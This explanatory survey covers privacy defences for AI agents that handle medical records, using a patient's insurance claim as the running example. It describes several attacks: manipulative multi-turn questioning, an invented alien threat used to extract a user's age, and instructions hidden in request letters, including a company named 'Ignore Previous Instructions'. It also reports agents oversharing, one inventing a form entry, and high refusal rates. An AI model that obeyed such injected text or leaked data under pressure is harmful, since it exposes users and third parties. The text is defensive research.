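| A derived fact | "Knee surgery on March 3" instead of the surgeon's notes | The insurer may not trust a summary it can't check |
| An expiry date | Access ends when the claim closes | The insurer keeps any copies it has made |
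| One-time access | The insurer can download the bill once | One download is enough to make a copy |

Only the first two methods keep information from the insurer altogether. Time limits are still useful for a record that grows. If Maria sees a psychiatrist next month, an insurer whose access has expired won't see the new entry.

A derived fact can reveal more than it seems to. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which an agent could not state a customer's income but could use it to assign a "standard", "premium" or "luxury" product. Anyone who knows the scheme can infer the income from the product. Maria's agent should check what the insurer could infer by combining the answer with what it already knows. For example, "No psychiatric treatment since 2021" implies that there was some before.

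*PrivacyFlow*, a system that plans an agent's disclosures in advance, tries the methods in a fixed order. It first leaves out data that the recipient doesn't need, then makes the remaining data less precise, then masks specific values, and asks the user only if these steps aren't enough. It gives priority to leaving data out when a general category or a masked field would itself be revealing. For example, a blacked-out paragraph under the heading "Psychiatric history" still suggests that the user has one.

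Even with this procedure, an agent can understand that it should send less and still choose the wrong piece of data. Half of the 200 failures that the procedure's developers examined came from sending more revealing content than the task required. In one, the agent sent an exact street address to somebody who only needed to confirm a ZIP code.

The agent also needs a way to enforce the limits it chooses. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose having a language model write a temporary policy for each task, with a readable reason for every rule, and a simple program enforce it. The model writes the policy using only information the developer trusts, so a malicious email can't change it. In a small test with 20 tasks, an agent with these policies completed 12 on average, compared with 14 for an unrestricted agent and none for an agent under a fixed ban on making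 changes. Unlike the unrestricted agent, the agent with these policies also refused to forward emails about security flaws when the user's task didn't call for it.

Such a policy for the insurer might be "view the scan report and the bill until June 30, because these support the physiotherapy claim." Maria could read it in seconds, and the hospital's authorization server could apply most of it without a language model.

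### AirGapAgent

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design for limiting releases, which separates the choice of data from the conversation with the recipient. The design addresses the risk that a third party could invent a situation in which disclosure seems reasonable. In the paper's example, a restaurant's booking system tells the agent that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless it reveals the user's age.

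AirGapAgent uses two language models:

1. The user gives the agent a task, such as booking a table.
2. A "minimizer" model reads the task, the user's privacy instructions and her data, and selects the data that the task needs. It never sees any message from the third party.
3. A second model talks to the third party. It has only the selected data, so no story can persuade it to reveal the rest.
4. If the third party needs something else, the agent refers that item to the user.

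The tests used invented user profiles of 26 fields each and tasks such as making a doctor's appointment. When asked straightforward questions, an ordinary agent based on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld. A single manipulative question reduced that to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. It still depends on the minimizer, because the second model can reveal any data the minimizer wrongly selects.

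The design is hard to apply to an outside request because Maria hasn't set a task for the minimizer to use. If the agent used the insurer's letter instead, the insurer would be writing the minimizer's instructions. The agent could build a substitute task from facts it has checked, such as "Maria's insurer is settling a claim for physiotherapy." The minimizer would select the documents that such a claim normally requires, and only then would another model read the letter. The agent would ask Maria about anything else the letter requested.

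### How much agents disclosed in 2026 tests

Several 2026 tests measured whether newer agents limit what they release. In most of them, agents disclosed far too much.

**Missing fields.** Cheong and colleagues studied what agents do when a web form asks for something the user hasn't provided. In their tests, the agent has a summary of the information it is meant to use, but it can also open more sensitive files. The website describes extra details as helpful but gives the agent no hidden commands. The researchers tested three agent programs with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms.

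In the tasks that agents completed, the average score for excessive disclosure was 36.2%, on a scale that combines the range of unneeded data with its sensitivity. The agents also disclosed 38.6% of the available details about other people. On the job application, some models instead invented an email address to fill the gap. When Maria's agent lacks the information for a field, it should leave the field empty or ask her.

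Strict instructions about which files to use reduced disclosure, but they also cut the share of completed tasks from 52.8% to 29.8%. Having another model check the form just before submission worked much better. It compared each field with the user's summary and deleted optional entries that the summary didn't support. In that test, the score for excessive disclosure fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and agents completed as many tasks as before. The remaining leaks came from sensitive details in required fields, which the check didn't change.

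*Capable but Careless* tested 15 agents on 117 ordinary requests, such as sending a colleague a status update. The user's apps held some facts that belonged in the message and others that didn't. On average, agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8%, close to Claude's rate, but refused 41.9% of the tasks. *Capable but Careless* searched for scenarios that made other models leak, so these rates are useful for comparing agents but don't estimate everyday risk.

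**Claims of authority.** Dong and colleagues gave agents a customer's age, gender, income and occupation for a task that didn't require them. In most sessions, a memo then claimed that the data was mandatory for reasons such as compliance or an audit. This resembles an insurer's letter that describes the whole file as "required for processing." The researchers tested five models at every combination of six levels of pressure and four levels of privacy instruction, for a total of 120 sessions.

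The agents put protected data into their outgoing messages in half of the sessions, usually most of the four facts. The rate fell from 66.7% with no stated privacy rule to 26.7% with the strictest rule. Under that rule, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, but the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Each combination ran only once per model, so the differences between models are rough estimates.

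**Long sequences of tasks.** The benchmark for *PrivacyFlow* contains 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Without PrivacyFlow, six models avoided a privacy violation in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks. Because errors accumulate, they completed 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences without a violation. PrivacyFlow reduced violations in individual tasks by 53% to 80%, but it also made some models less useful, and a test with one of them took almost four times as long.

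PrivacyFlow can consult the user, and how often it did so depended heavily on the model. It consulted a simulated user in 3.1% of tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 25.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% with GPT-5.4. Counting approved consultations as safe raised GPT-5.4's success rate on whole sequences from 69.9% to 98.2%. But the simulated user accepted most proposals with little resistance, and answering took it no effort. A real user asked about nine tasks in ten would soon stop reading the questions.

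Privacy instructions seem to help much more in some tests than in others. In the PrivacyFlow study, a general instruction to protect privacy changed the share of clean tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and made one model worse. In *Capable but Careless*, three more specific instructions each cut leakage by at least 33 points on the tasks that agents attempted. One of these, which required the agent to name the recipient and what would be appropriate for that recipient before writing, also raised the share of messages with everything required from 63.2% to 86.3%. The benchmarks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Maria's agent should write down who will receive the data and what they need before it opens her file.

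These tests mostly measure disclosure during the user's own tasks. None tests an agent that receives an unsolicited request from an insurer and has to choose among granting, narrowing, asking and refusing. That could be harder, because the requester sets the terms, or easier, because an agent with no task to finish has less reason to volunteer anything. The tests also used models that their developers have since replaced, so current agents may do better. The submission check probably applies best to these requests, since it only compares the data about to be sent with what the user has authorized.

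### Records that describe other people

Maria's file also contains information about other people. The surgeon may have noted that her mother has a clotting disorder, and the admission form gives a friend's phone number as an emergency contact. These people don't know about the insurer's request and have no agent taking part in the decision.

Agents handle other people's details badly. On medical forms with fields for family contacts, most models in Cheong and colleagues' study disclosed all of the available details about other people in the tasks they completed, even when the website did nothing to encourage it.

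Maria's approval doesn't remove the harm to her mother. Let $K$ be the expected harm to other people if the release goes ahead. Assuming again that Maria answers accurately, the losses become

$$L_{\text{grant}} = (1-p)H + K, \qquad L_{\text{ask}} = c + pK.$$

If $K$ is 10 for the surgeon's notes, the loss is 15 for granting and 10.5 for asking, because Maria will probably say yes. The loss for refusing is still 4.75. The date and type of operation reveal nothing about her mother, so the loss for the narrowed grant stays at 0.75 and narrowing remains the best answer.

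*PrivacyFlow* puts sensitive data about other people in its highest risk category. It checks whether they have authorized the disclosure, and blocks high-risk releases however useful they are. A complete ban would be too strict in Maria's case, since the surgeon's name on a scan report is an ordinary part of the record and her physiotherapist may need it. Under contextual integrity, sharing the notes involves two flows with different data subjects, and the agent should judge each separately. The clotting disorder may be appropriate to share with an anesthetist planning Maria's next operation, but the insurer doesn't need it to pay for knee exercises.

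Some information can't be divided this way. A genetic test result for Maria also reveals information about her mother and any siblings, even if their names are removed. The agent should not release such a result on its own authority. When it asks Maria, it should tell her which relatives the result could affect so that she can talk to them first.

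## Requesters who manipulate the agent or piece answers together

The expected-loss rule works only if the agent's estimates are sound, and a dishonest requester can distort them. An insurer's representative could press the agent over a long conversation, hide instructions to the model in a letter, or ask harmless-looking questions whose answers together reveal Maria's psychiatric history. Checking credentials doesn't prevent this, because a real insurer with a valid certificate can do all of these things.

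### Pressure in conversation

Manipulative requesters usually use tactics familiar from fraud against people. They invent a deadline, say that Maria has already agreed, or start with an easy question and gradually ask for more. The agent can expose the first two by calling back and checking its own records. The gradual approach is harder to resist because each question looks much like one the agent has just answered.

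*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025; first titled *Beyond Jailbreaking*) tested this by having language models question an agent that held private records. In one scenario, the agent worked for a hospital and had to help an insurer verify a claim, using a patient's records in which each item was labeled as appropriate or inappropriate to disclose. A second model played the insurer and tried to get one forbidden item, such as the patient's family medical history. After each reply, it revised a private plan and wrote a polite question based on it. A third model, which was given the forbidden item, checked for leaks.

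In the other scenario, the agent scheduled a job interview using a calendar that also showed confidential meetings and interviews with other employers. Conversations could last 100 turns, and each test covered 20 people. The table shows how often the agent revealed the protected item:

| Protected item | Repeated single questions | An earlier multi-turn attack | The new attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
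| Family medical history | 15% | 55% | 65–75% |
| Confidential meetings | 0% | 0% | 35–45% |
| Interviews with other employers | 0% | 0% | 55% |

With an honest requester, the same agent usually finished its task in two to five turns and leaked nothing. A developer who tested it only with honest requesters, or only with the older attacks on the calendar, would have thought it safe.

The attackers usually avoided finishing the official task, since that would have ended the conversation. In one exchange, the agent first said the records showed no family history of heart disease. The attacker then mentioned new guidelines on genetic testing, and the agent volunteered that someone on the mother's side had died early of a heart attack.

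The attack's success also depended on the attacker's model. Against the same agent, the smallest attacking model obtained the family history in 55% of conversations and the largest in 90%. An insurer may well be able to afford a better model than Maria can.

These results suggest limiting the length of a conversation. For attackers that planned several steps ahead, the chance of a leak per turn peaked after about 10 to 20 exchanges, so a limit of six exchanges would stop many of them without hindering an honest insurer. It would be less useful against attackers that only adapted to each reply, because their chance of success was highest at the start. The limit also has to carry over to new conversations, or the insurer could start again.

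### Results with stronger models

Das and colleagues used a fairly small open model as the agent. Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025), in *ConVerse*, tested seven models from the leading companies. In this benchmark, a user's assistant plans a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package by talking to a service provider's agent, which asks for private data and gives a plausible reason. For example, a property agent asks about the user's retirement plans and says that knowing them will help it find a suitable home.

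The benchmark has 12 invented users and 864 attacks. Of the attacks, 611 are attempts to get private data and 253 are attempts to make the assistant do something unwanted, such as cancel an appointment or buy a more expensive service. On the travel tasks, attempts to get private data succeeded 88.5% of the time against GPT-5, 55.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 27.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The attacks worked best when the data seemed relevant to the task. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed health data in 96% of attempts when the task was insurance, compared with 50% when it was buying a home. This puts Maria at risk, because her insurer can make almost any question about her health sound relevant.

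The scoring is strict about detail, so an assistant fails if it gives the right kind of information but too much of it, such as saying which relatives visit each month when "needs a guest room" would do. But that accounts for only part of the problem, because Claude Sonnet 4 also leaked data unrelated to insurance in 58% of attempts.

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but the relationship is loose. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost the same share of the travel tasks (97% and 95%), yet GPT-5's leak rate was more than 30 points higher, so an assistant can be useful without leaking as much as GPT-5 did.

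Later studies found leaks even without a hostile requester. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) simulated cooperative conversations between two agents built on open models. Lengthening a conversation from one turn to six raised leakage by up to three times. Models that shared more of the information the task needed also leaked more. Llama 3.1 8B leaked the least, revealing only 0.8% of the facts it should have withheld, but it shared only about a quarter of the facts it should have shared.

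*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 office tasks worded to induce an agent to share too much. Claude Opus 5 leaked something in 32.5% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. The agents protected credit card numbers fairly well, with an average leak rate of 17.1%, but disclosed personal preferences 84.7% of the time. A surgeon's remark about Maria's mood is more like a preference than a card number, because only the context makes it private.

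Running each task five times raised the leak rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. A requester could exploit this variation by repeating a request until the agent leaks the data. Maria's agent should therefore store its decision and give the same answer to a repeated request, unless the requester supplies new evidence that the agent can check.

### Instructions hidden in a request

The insurer's letter, its attachments and the "purpose" field of a form can all contain text meant for the model. Such text can change the agent's decision even if the requester never talks to the agent. An attacker can get past a filter for suspicious wording by finding one phrasing it misses.

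Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, remove the free text instead of trying to judge it. For Maria, their method could work like this:

1. A converter model reads the insurer's letter and fills in a fixed form with the requester, the documents, the purpose and the deadline.
2. An ordinary program checks the form. Each document must be on the hospital's list, the purpose must be on a list of known purposes, and the deadline must be a date. The program deletes everything else.
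3. The program replaces names with neutral labels. A company called "Ignore Previous Instructions" becomes "company_3".
4. The model that makes the decision reads only the checked form.

The form gives an attacker very few ways to manipulate the agent. With 10 kinds of requester, 12 purposes and 40 documents, there are 4,800 possible single-document requests. A developer could test the agent on all of them, but not on every letter a requester might write.

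A separate model makes Maria's data less precise before her assistant receives it. In the paper's travel example, a home address becomes "Paris area". This model never sees the outsider's messages, so they can't influence it. The two protections work better together, as the results for GPT-5 on ConVerse's travel tasks show:

| Protection | Successful attempts to get private data |
|---|---|
| None | 88.5% |
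| Less precise data only | 29.3% |
| Structured messages only | 20.7% |
| Both | 7.8% |

The assistant completed about as much of each task with both protections as with neither. Together, they reduced the rate across all three subject areas from 84.7% to 10.2% for GPT-5 and from 72.9% to 16.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also adapted AirGapAgent, the earlier design that selects data before the conversation starts. On a subset of the travel attacks, the adapted version leaked data in 67.3% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the new design. AirGapAgent did much better in its original tests, but ConVerse's attackers often ask for details of something the task needs, and a filter that can only pass or block an item will pass it in full.

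### What a structured request loses

The program in step 2 checks whether a value is allowed, not whether it is true. If a letter from the insurer's marketing department misleads the converter into entering "claim settlement" as the purpose, the program will accept it because that purpose is on the list. The agent should take the requester's identity from its credentials and the purpose from a signed field that the insurer filled in itself, so that if the insurer lies about the purpose, it can't blame the converter.

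The form also removes warning signs. A threatening letter full of odd claims might make a person suspicious, but the same request on the form would look like any other. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that false offers look more credible without the sales talk. They reply that an assistant could benefit from such clues only if it could read the sales talk without being persuaded by it.

A form with a fixed list of purposes can also prevent honest requesters from giving a good reason. The physiotherapist might want the surgeon's notes because the type of repair limits how far Maria can safely bend her knee, and the form may have no place for that. The agent could show Maria the explanation, clearly labeled as the physiotherapist's own words, without showing it to the decision model. Maria would have to answer an extra question, but only when a request didn't fit the form.

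Structured fields can also contain free text that the agent releases along with them. Some of the remaining leaks in the tests came from permitted fields such as "recent claim history", where the stored entry contained specific items and amounts. A field called "reason for surgery" in Maria's file could hold a paragraph that mentions her depression. The agent should check a field's contents as well as its name before releasing it.

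### Policies enforced outside the model

Some attacks will still get through, so a program outside the model should limit what a manipulated agent can release. Tsai and Bagdasarian propose a system called Conseca that does this with task policies. A model writes these policies, so someone has to decide which information that model may trust. Even an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, so a developer might trust only addresses from the user's own company.

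When a planted email asked the agent to forward messages about security flaws, Conseca allowed the forwarding in only one task, where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. That instruction gave the email's sender authority over the agent. Maria would make the same mistake if she told her agent to "send the insurer whatever it needs", because the insurer could then decide what the agent may send.

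A policy can also restrict the wrong thing. The paper's sample policy for answering urgent work emails restricts the sender, recipient and subject line, but not the body, so an agent could follow it and still tell a colleague something private. For Maria's records, it's better to set the limit in the hospital's access token. If the token covers only the scan report and the bill, the insurer can't use it to fetch the surgeon's notes, whatever it persuades the agent to write. The agent also shouldn't hold copies of the notes, since it could quote from them in a message.

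Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, propose a more flexible arrangement in which a separate reasoning engine would judge each disclosure while the main model talks to the requester. The engine could supply a summary or hide names instead of refusing. They expect a separate engine to be easier to audit but slower, and possibly less aware of the context. They report no experiments. An engine that reads the conversation to understand the context could be open to the same manipulation as the main model.

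A program also enforces any mistakes in its policy. Thornton and colleagues, whose gate for clinical documents never reads the text of a request, tested whether language models could write the access labels that the gate applies. The models got the sensitivity level right for 78% to 86% of documents, but some got the list of permitted roles right for as few as 23%. When the models labeled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions changed, depending on the model. Maria's agent can draft a policy, but she or somebody accountable to her should check who would get access under it.

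### Harmless answers that add up

An agent can reveal a diagnosis without mentioning it. In another of Das and colleagues' tests, the attacker tried to work out a patient's mental health condition from clues. One agent mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred depression. To measure its confidence, the attacker guessed 20 times from varied versions of the conversation and counted how often the guesses agreed. With a threshold of 90% agreement, it identified the condition in 70% of cases.

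The attacker also diagnosed conditions in patients who had none, partly because the agent had discussed anxiety and depression in general terms. An insurer's wrong guess could also harm Maria. Her agent should decline to discuss conditions hypothetically, even if it would reveal nothing from her file.

Making each fact less precise doesn't fully protect the user. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that a region, a family structure, an allergy and a few unavailable dates can together identify one person. So the agent has to judge each answer together with everything the requester has already learned.

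Database researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name query auditing. In the university lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov uses the term "online auditing" for the version in which questions arrive one at a time. Before answering each question, the auditor checks whether the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal something forbidden.

### Refusals that reveal the answer

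Suppose a clinic's database records how many therapy sessions each of three patients has had. Researchers may ask for totals and maximums, but nobody may learn an individual patient's number. A requester asks for the maximum and learns that it is 9. This doesn't reveal any patient's number, because any of the three could have had 9 sessions.

The requester then asks for the highest number of sessions among the first two patients. If it is also 9, the answer shows only that the third patient had no more than 9, so the auditor gives it. If it is lower, such as 7, the answer would show that the third patient had exactly 9, so the auditor refuses. But the requester knows how the auditor works and that it refuses only in this case, so the refusal reveals that the third patient had 9 sessions.

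Shmatikov gives an example, credited to Kobbi Nissim, in which a single refusal reveals everyone's data. The requester learns that three numbers add up to 15, then asks for the highest. The auditor refuses, which it would do only if all three were 5. Kenthapadi explains in the thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that earlier work had overlooked the information in refusals, so an attacker could use some proposed auditors to breach the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

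The remedy is to decide on a refusal without consulting the protected values. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, call this simulatable auditing. If $q_1, \dots, q_t$ are the questions so far and $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the replies to the earlier ones, the decision on question $t$ has the form

$$D_t = f(q_1, \dots, q_t;\; a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

The formula depends on the stored values only through replies the requester already has. The requester could therefore work out the decision alone, or "simulate" the auditor, and so learns nothing from a refusal.

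To apply this, the auditor considers every set of values that fits the earlier replies and refuses to answer if the true answer would expose someone under any of those sets. After the first reply of 9, the three numbers could be 5, 7 and 9, and the answer to the second question would then expose the third patient. The auditor therefore always refuses that question, even when the real numbers are 9, 5 and 7 and the answer would be harmless.

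A simulatable auditor answers fewer questions. If the three numbers are all different and each patient is equally likely to have the highest, the third patient has it one time in three, so an auditor that looked at the numbers would answer the second question two times in three. A simulatable auditor never answers it. Later designs try to allow more answers by limiting, rather than eliminating, what a refusal reveals.

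The order of the questions matters too. If the requester had started with the first two patients, the auditor would have answered that question and then refused the one about all three. An agent that answers requests in the order they arrive could use up its safe answers on unimportant ones.

### A question about one diagnosis

Suppose the insurer asks whether Maria has ever had treatment for depression. If the agent says no when the answer is no and refuses only when the answer is yes, the insurer can infer from any refusal that she has had treatment.

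If 20% of the insurer's customers have had such treatment and all their agents follow this policy, a refusal raises the probability from 20% to 100%. The agents could also refuse at random for a tenth of the customers who haven't had treatment. The probability after a refusal would then be

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.10} \approx 71\%.$$

That is still far too revealing. If the agents refuse for everyone, the probability stays at 20%.

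Maria's agent should therefore decide from the question alone, before opening her file. It could decline every question about diagnoses unrelated to the claim, whether about depression, diabetes or a condition she has never had. The drawback is that she can't easily benefit from good news. A quick "no" about diabetes might have satisfied the insurer, which may now delay the claim or ask her directly. But if she made exceptions for favorable answers, a refusal would again suggest an unfavorable one.

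The agent could give the same information away through delays. If it answers the question about diabetes in one second but takes three hours to answer the one about depression because it is asking Maria, the insurer can guess why. The agent should decide whether to ask her based on the type of question, not on what the file contains.

Narrowing a request can reveal something too. In the earlier calculation for the surgeon's notes, the harm of a wrong release was 100 because the notes mention Maria's depression. If the insurer receives full notes for most patients but only a date and a type of operation for Maria, it may suspect that her notes contain something sensitive. The agent could avoid this by setting the harm according to the type of document, since any surgeon's notes might mention other illnesses. It would then sometimes narrow a request for harmless notes.

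Even the rule can be a clue if Maria adopts it only after her treatment. A default that the provider gives all its users reveals less than a rule she writes herself. The wording of a refusal should also be standard. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that a reply that seems evasive is more likely to draw a pointed follow-up question, which gives the agent another chance to leak. The paper therefore scores whole conversations instead of single messages.

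### Limits on total disclosure

The agent needs a record of what it has told each requester so that it can judge its answers in combination. If the insurer asks which medicines Maria takes, the agent should consider the possible answers as well as the true one. Some of them, such as sertraline, would suggest a diagnosis, so the agent should refuse the question whatever she takes.

A language model could play the attacker. The agent would give it the ledger and each possible answer, and ask it to guess Maria's diagnoses. If any answer led to a confident guess, the agent would refuse, whether or not the guess was right. If it refused only when the guess was right, the refusal itself would reveal information about her diagnoses.

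The agent should limit the total information it gives each requester, which is the precision of its answers multiplied by their number. A fixed number of questions per requester would be simpler, but a single request for the whole file reveals more than twenty requests for appointment times. *AuditLock* (2026) illustrates the effect of precision with simulations of a database that reports averages over 200 to 800 hidden labels. An attacker recovered every label after asking about 60% as many questions as there were labels. Slight rounding of the answers barely helped, while coarser rounding or enough random noise almost always prevented a complete recovery.

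The agent can give less precise answers, such as the month of an operation instead of the day. Adding random noise to one person's medical record is a poor choice, because a false date could invalidate a claim and listing the wrong medicine could injure the patient.

Choosing a limit is hard, and so is checking it perfectly. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) points out that an attacker can scatter harmful questions among innocent ones, and that detecting them can take an impractical amount of computation. Maria's agent has an easier task than a large database because it protects a few important secrets and probably receives few requests, so an approximate check may be good enough.

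The ledger will also be incomplete, because the insurer has its own records of Maria's claims and the hospital can lawfully send the insurer some data without consulting her agent. The agent should therefore start the insurer's ledger with what an insurer normally knows.

### Requesters who collude or return under new names

Keeping a separate ledger for each requester fails if requesters share what they learn. The insurer could ask for the dates of Maria's appointments, a document-collection company for the names of her clinics, and a marketing firm for her pharmacy. Each answer might pass the agent's check, but together they could show that she saw a psychiatrist every Tuesday. A single requester could do the same by writing from a new email address each time.

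*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) addresses collusion in services that let many accounts search the same private documents. It gives a provable upper bound on how much colluding accounts could have learned jointly, and uses a ledger of their searches to estimate how many are working together. An outside verifier can check the result without seeing the document index. But the method doesn't change what the service retrieves, so it measures the leak without stopping it. Maria's agent would also receive too few requests to estimate reliably who was colluding.

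The safest policy would be to treat all requesters as one. A group could then learn no more than a single requester could, but the agent would have to treat the insurer as if it had already seen the scan report that the physiotherapist received, and it would refuse many requests whose answers would help Maria. A more practical policy is to keep one shared ledger for the few secrets she most wants to protect, such as her depression and her mother's clotting disorder, and a separate ledger for each requester for everything else.

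Some requesters should share a ledger for ordinary facts too, such as the insurer and the company that collects its documents. All requesters whose identity the agent can't verify should also share one, so that nobody can get a new allowance by using a new email address. Somebody could use up that allowance with fake requests, but this would block only other unverified requesters, who can still prove who they are.

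A shared ledger can make refusals informative. If the agent refuses the physiotherapist because of something it told the insurer, she may realize that somebody else has been asking about Maria. She can't predict the refusal from her own questions and answers, so the decision isn't simulatable for her. The agent can avoid this for the depression records by always refusing every outside requester, because then the refusal doesn't depend on the ledger. Maria can still release the records herself if a doctor needs them.

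## Training an agent to make these decisions

An agent's prompt can contain good advice about privacy, but models often apply it clumsily. Research quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) found that instructions to protect privacy made models overgeneralize, sharing everything or nothing. Models also leaked different facts when given the same prompt again.

Training changes the model itself, and most of the work on privacy decisions does this with reinforcement learning. The model answers a practice request several times, a program scores each answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns depends on the practice requests and on how the program scores the answers.

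### What a training example contains

An example for Maria's agent needs four parts:

1. **The request.** The insurer wants the surgeon's notes to settle a claim.
2. **Evidence about the requester.** The insurer's signature is valid, but nobody has confirmed the purpose.
3. **What the agent knows about the user.** Maria has said to be careful with her health data, and has approved bills for earlier claims.
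4. **The right answer.** This is grant, narrow, ask or refuse. For a narrowed grant, it also lists the documents to release.

If the second part were missing, the model could judge a requester only by the letter's wording. Without the third, two users' different answers to the same request would look contradictory, and the model would learn whichever answer was more common.

The label should also include the reason for a refusal. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* distinguishes refusals based on the task's context from those based on one user's policy. If both had the same label, a model trained on Maria's unusual refusals might refuse the same requests for everyone.

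"Ask" is the hardest label to collect, because people's recorded decisions are mostly yes or no. A developer could apply this label when users with similar instructions and histories split about evenly between yes and no. None of the training studies below covers all four answers. They mostly train agents to write messages that contain the right facts.

### Where the right answers come from

Law is the most orderly source of labels. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule-based reward to train models on the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and HIPAA. But privacy law mostly sets out what a record holder may do, not what a patient wants. A model that learned only from HIPAA might send the insurer everything the law allows for payment, even if Maria would rather pay for the physiotherapy herself.

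Surveys of norms show what most people consider appropriate. A model trained on them would make the same mistake every time for a user who disagrees with the majority. It would also learn firm answers to questions that divide the public.

The user's own choices avoid that problem. *CIDER* (2026) contains people's yes-or-no answers to nine versions of a disclosure, which differ in ways such as how detailed they are and how easily they identify someone. These labels would help with narrowing, since they show where a person's yes turns into a no. But people grant too much, and a model trained on their choices would learn to do the same. Collecting the choices can also reduce privacy. Flemings and colleagues point out that earlier privacy assistants required users to upload their preferences and past decisions to a central organization.

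Choices that people revise after reflection should include fewer careless approvals. Collecting these choices is expensive, though, and whoever writes the explanation that prompts the reflection can influence what people choose. If an insurer's partner wrote it, the model could learn the partner's preferences from labels that appear to reflect the users' own.

Many developers save money by having another language model write the labels. The new model then learns the older model's standard for what counts as private.

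### A reward for needed and forbidden facts

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used labels of this cheaper sort. Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes how they built 729 examples:

1. They combined a setting such as email, a domain such as health care, and one of three transmission principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent.
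2. GPT-4 turned each combination into a short scenario with a task, a sender and a recipient. It also listed the types of information that the task required and those that the principle restricted.
3. GPT-4 filled in the details, mixed the two kinds of information together, and chose keywords that a program could search for.

In one example, Sophia Morgan's assistant has to book a table for a private event. The restaurant needs her name, the date and the number of guests. The assistant can also see a bank reference and notes about her diabetes, which it should leave out.

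The model first reasons about whether each fact belongs in the message, then writes it. If $A$ is the set of required keywords and $D$ the set of restricted ones, the reward is

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}.$$

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. A perfect message scores 1, while an empty message and a message that reveals everything both score 0, so the reward isn't biased toward silence or oversharing. But the penalty is the same for every restricted keyword, so revealing the bank reference lowers the score as much as revealing the diabetes.

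Searching for keywords also causes errors. The keyword for Sophia's medical notes is "Diabetes_Management_DrLee", so the reward would not penalize a message that mentioned her diabetes in ordinary words. Another restricted keyword is "private", so the reward would penalize the assistant for asking about a private event. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is coarse, though simple and easy to audit.

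They trained six small open models and tested them on examples held back from training. These are the results for three of them, before and after training:

| Model | Left out all restricted facts | Included all required facts | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.8% → 89.1% | 67.3% → 82.8% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9% → 75.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6% → 78.1% | 67.2% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

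The test set was small and came from the same generator as the training data, so results on an outside benchmark, PrivacyLens, are more informative. PrivacyLens gives an agent a task and a history of messages and tool use, then checks whether its final action reveals anything sensitive. A judge model also rates helpfulness from 0 to 3. Because an agent can avoid leaks by refusing everything, the benchmark reports a separate leak rate for helpful responses only.

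For Qwen2.5-7B, that rate was 52.4%. A prompt to reason about contextual integrity reduced it to 45.7%, and training reduced it to 33.9%, with helpfulness almost unchanged. So the skill transferred to longer and messier situations than those in training. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model from early 2025, reached 25.4% with the reasoning prompt and no special training.

A leak rate of one in three helpful responses is far too high for medical records. PrivacyLens is also a poor test of how an agent handles an insurer that keeps asking, because, as *PrivacyFlow* points out, it supplies the whole context at the start and evaluates a single final action.

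### Learning from human judgments

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) used the judgments of 599 people instead of keywords. Language models generated 1,350 scenarios in which an agent had to send a message or post something, and each scenario came with two candidate messages. Annotators marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or omitted something useful, chose the better one and explained why.

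After they answered, they saw an AI-written summary that listed which facts appeared in each message without saying which were private. They could then revise their answers. This is a modest way to collect labels that people have revised after reflection, and having them answer first limits the summary's influence.

Pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78% of the time. Tamber and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement reflects real differences in values, in which case better labeling wouldn't remove it.

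They turned the annotations into a reward in two ways. In one, they trained a separate reward model to predict people's preferences and leak labels, then used it to score new messages. In the other, a judge model read the annotators' notes on the two original messages each time it scored new ones for the same scenario. They also trained the same agents with Lan and colleagues' reward and data. The best result came from Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, one of the three small open models they trained:

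| Reward used in training | Leaked | Omitted something useful | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
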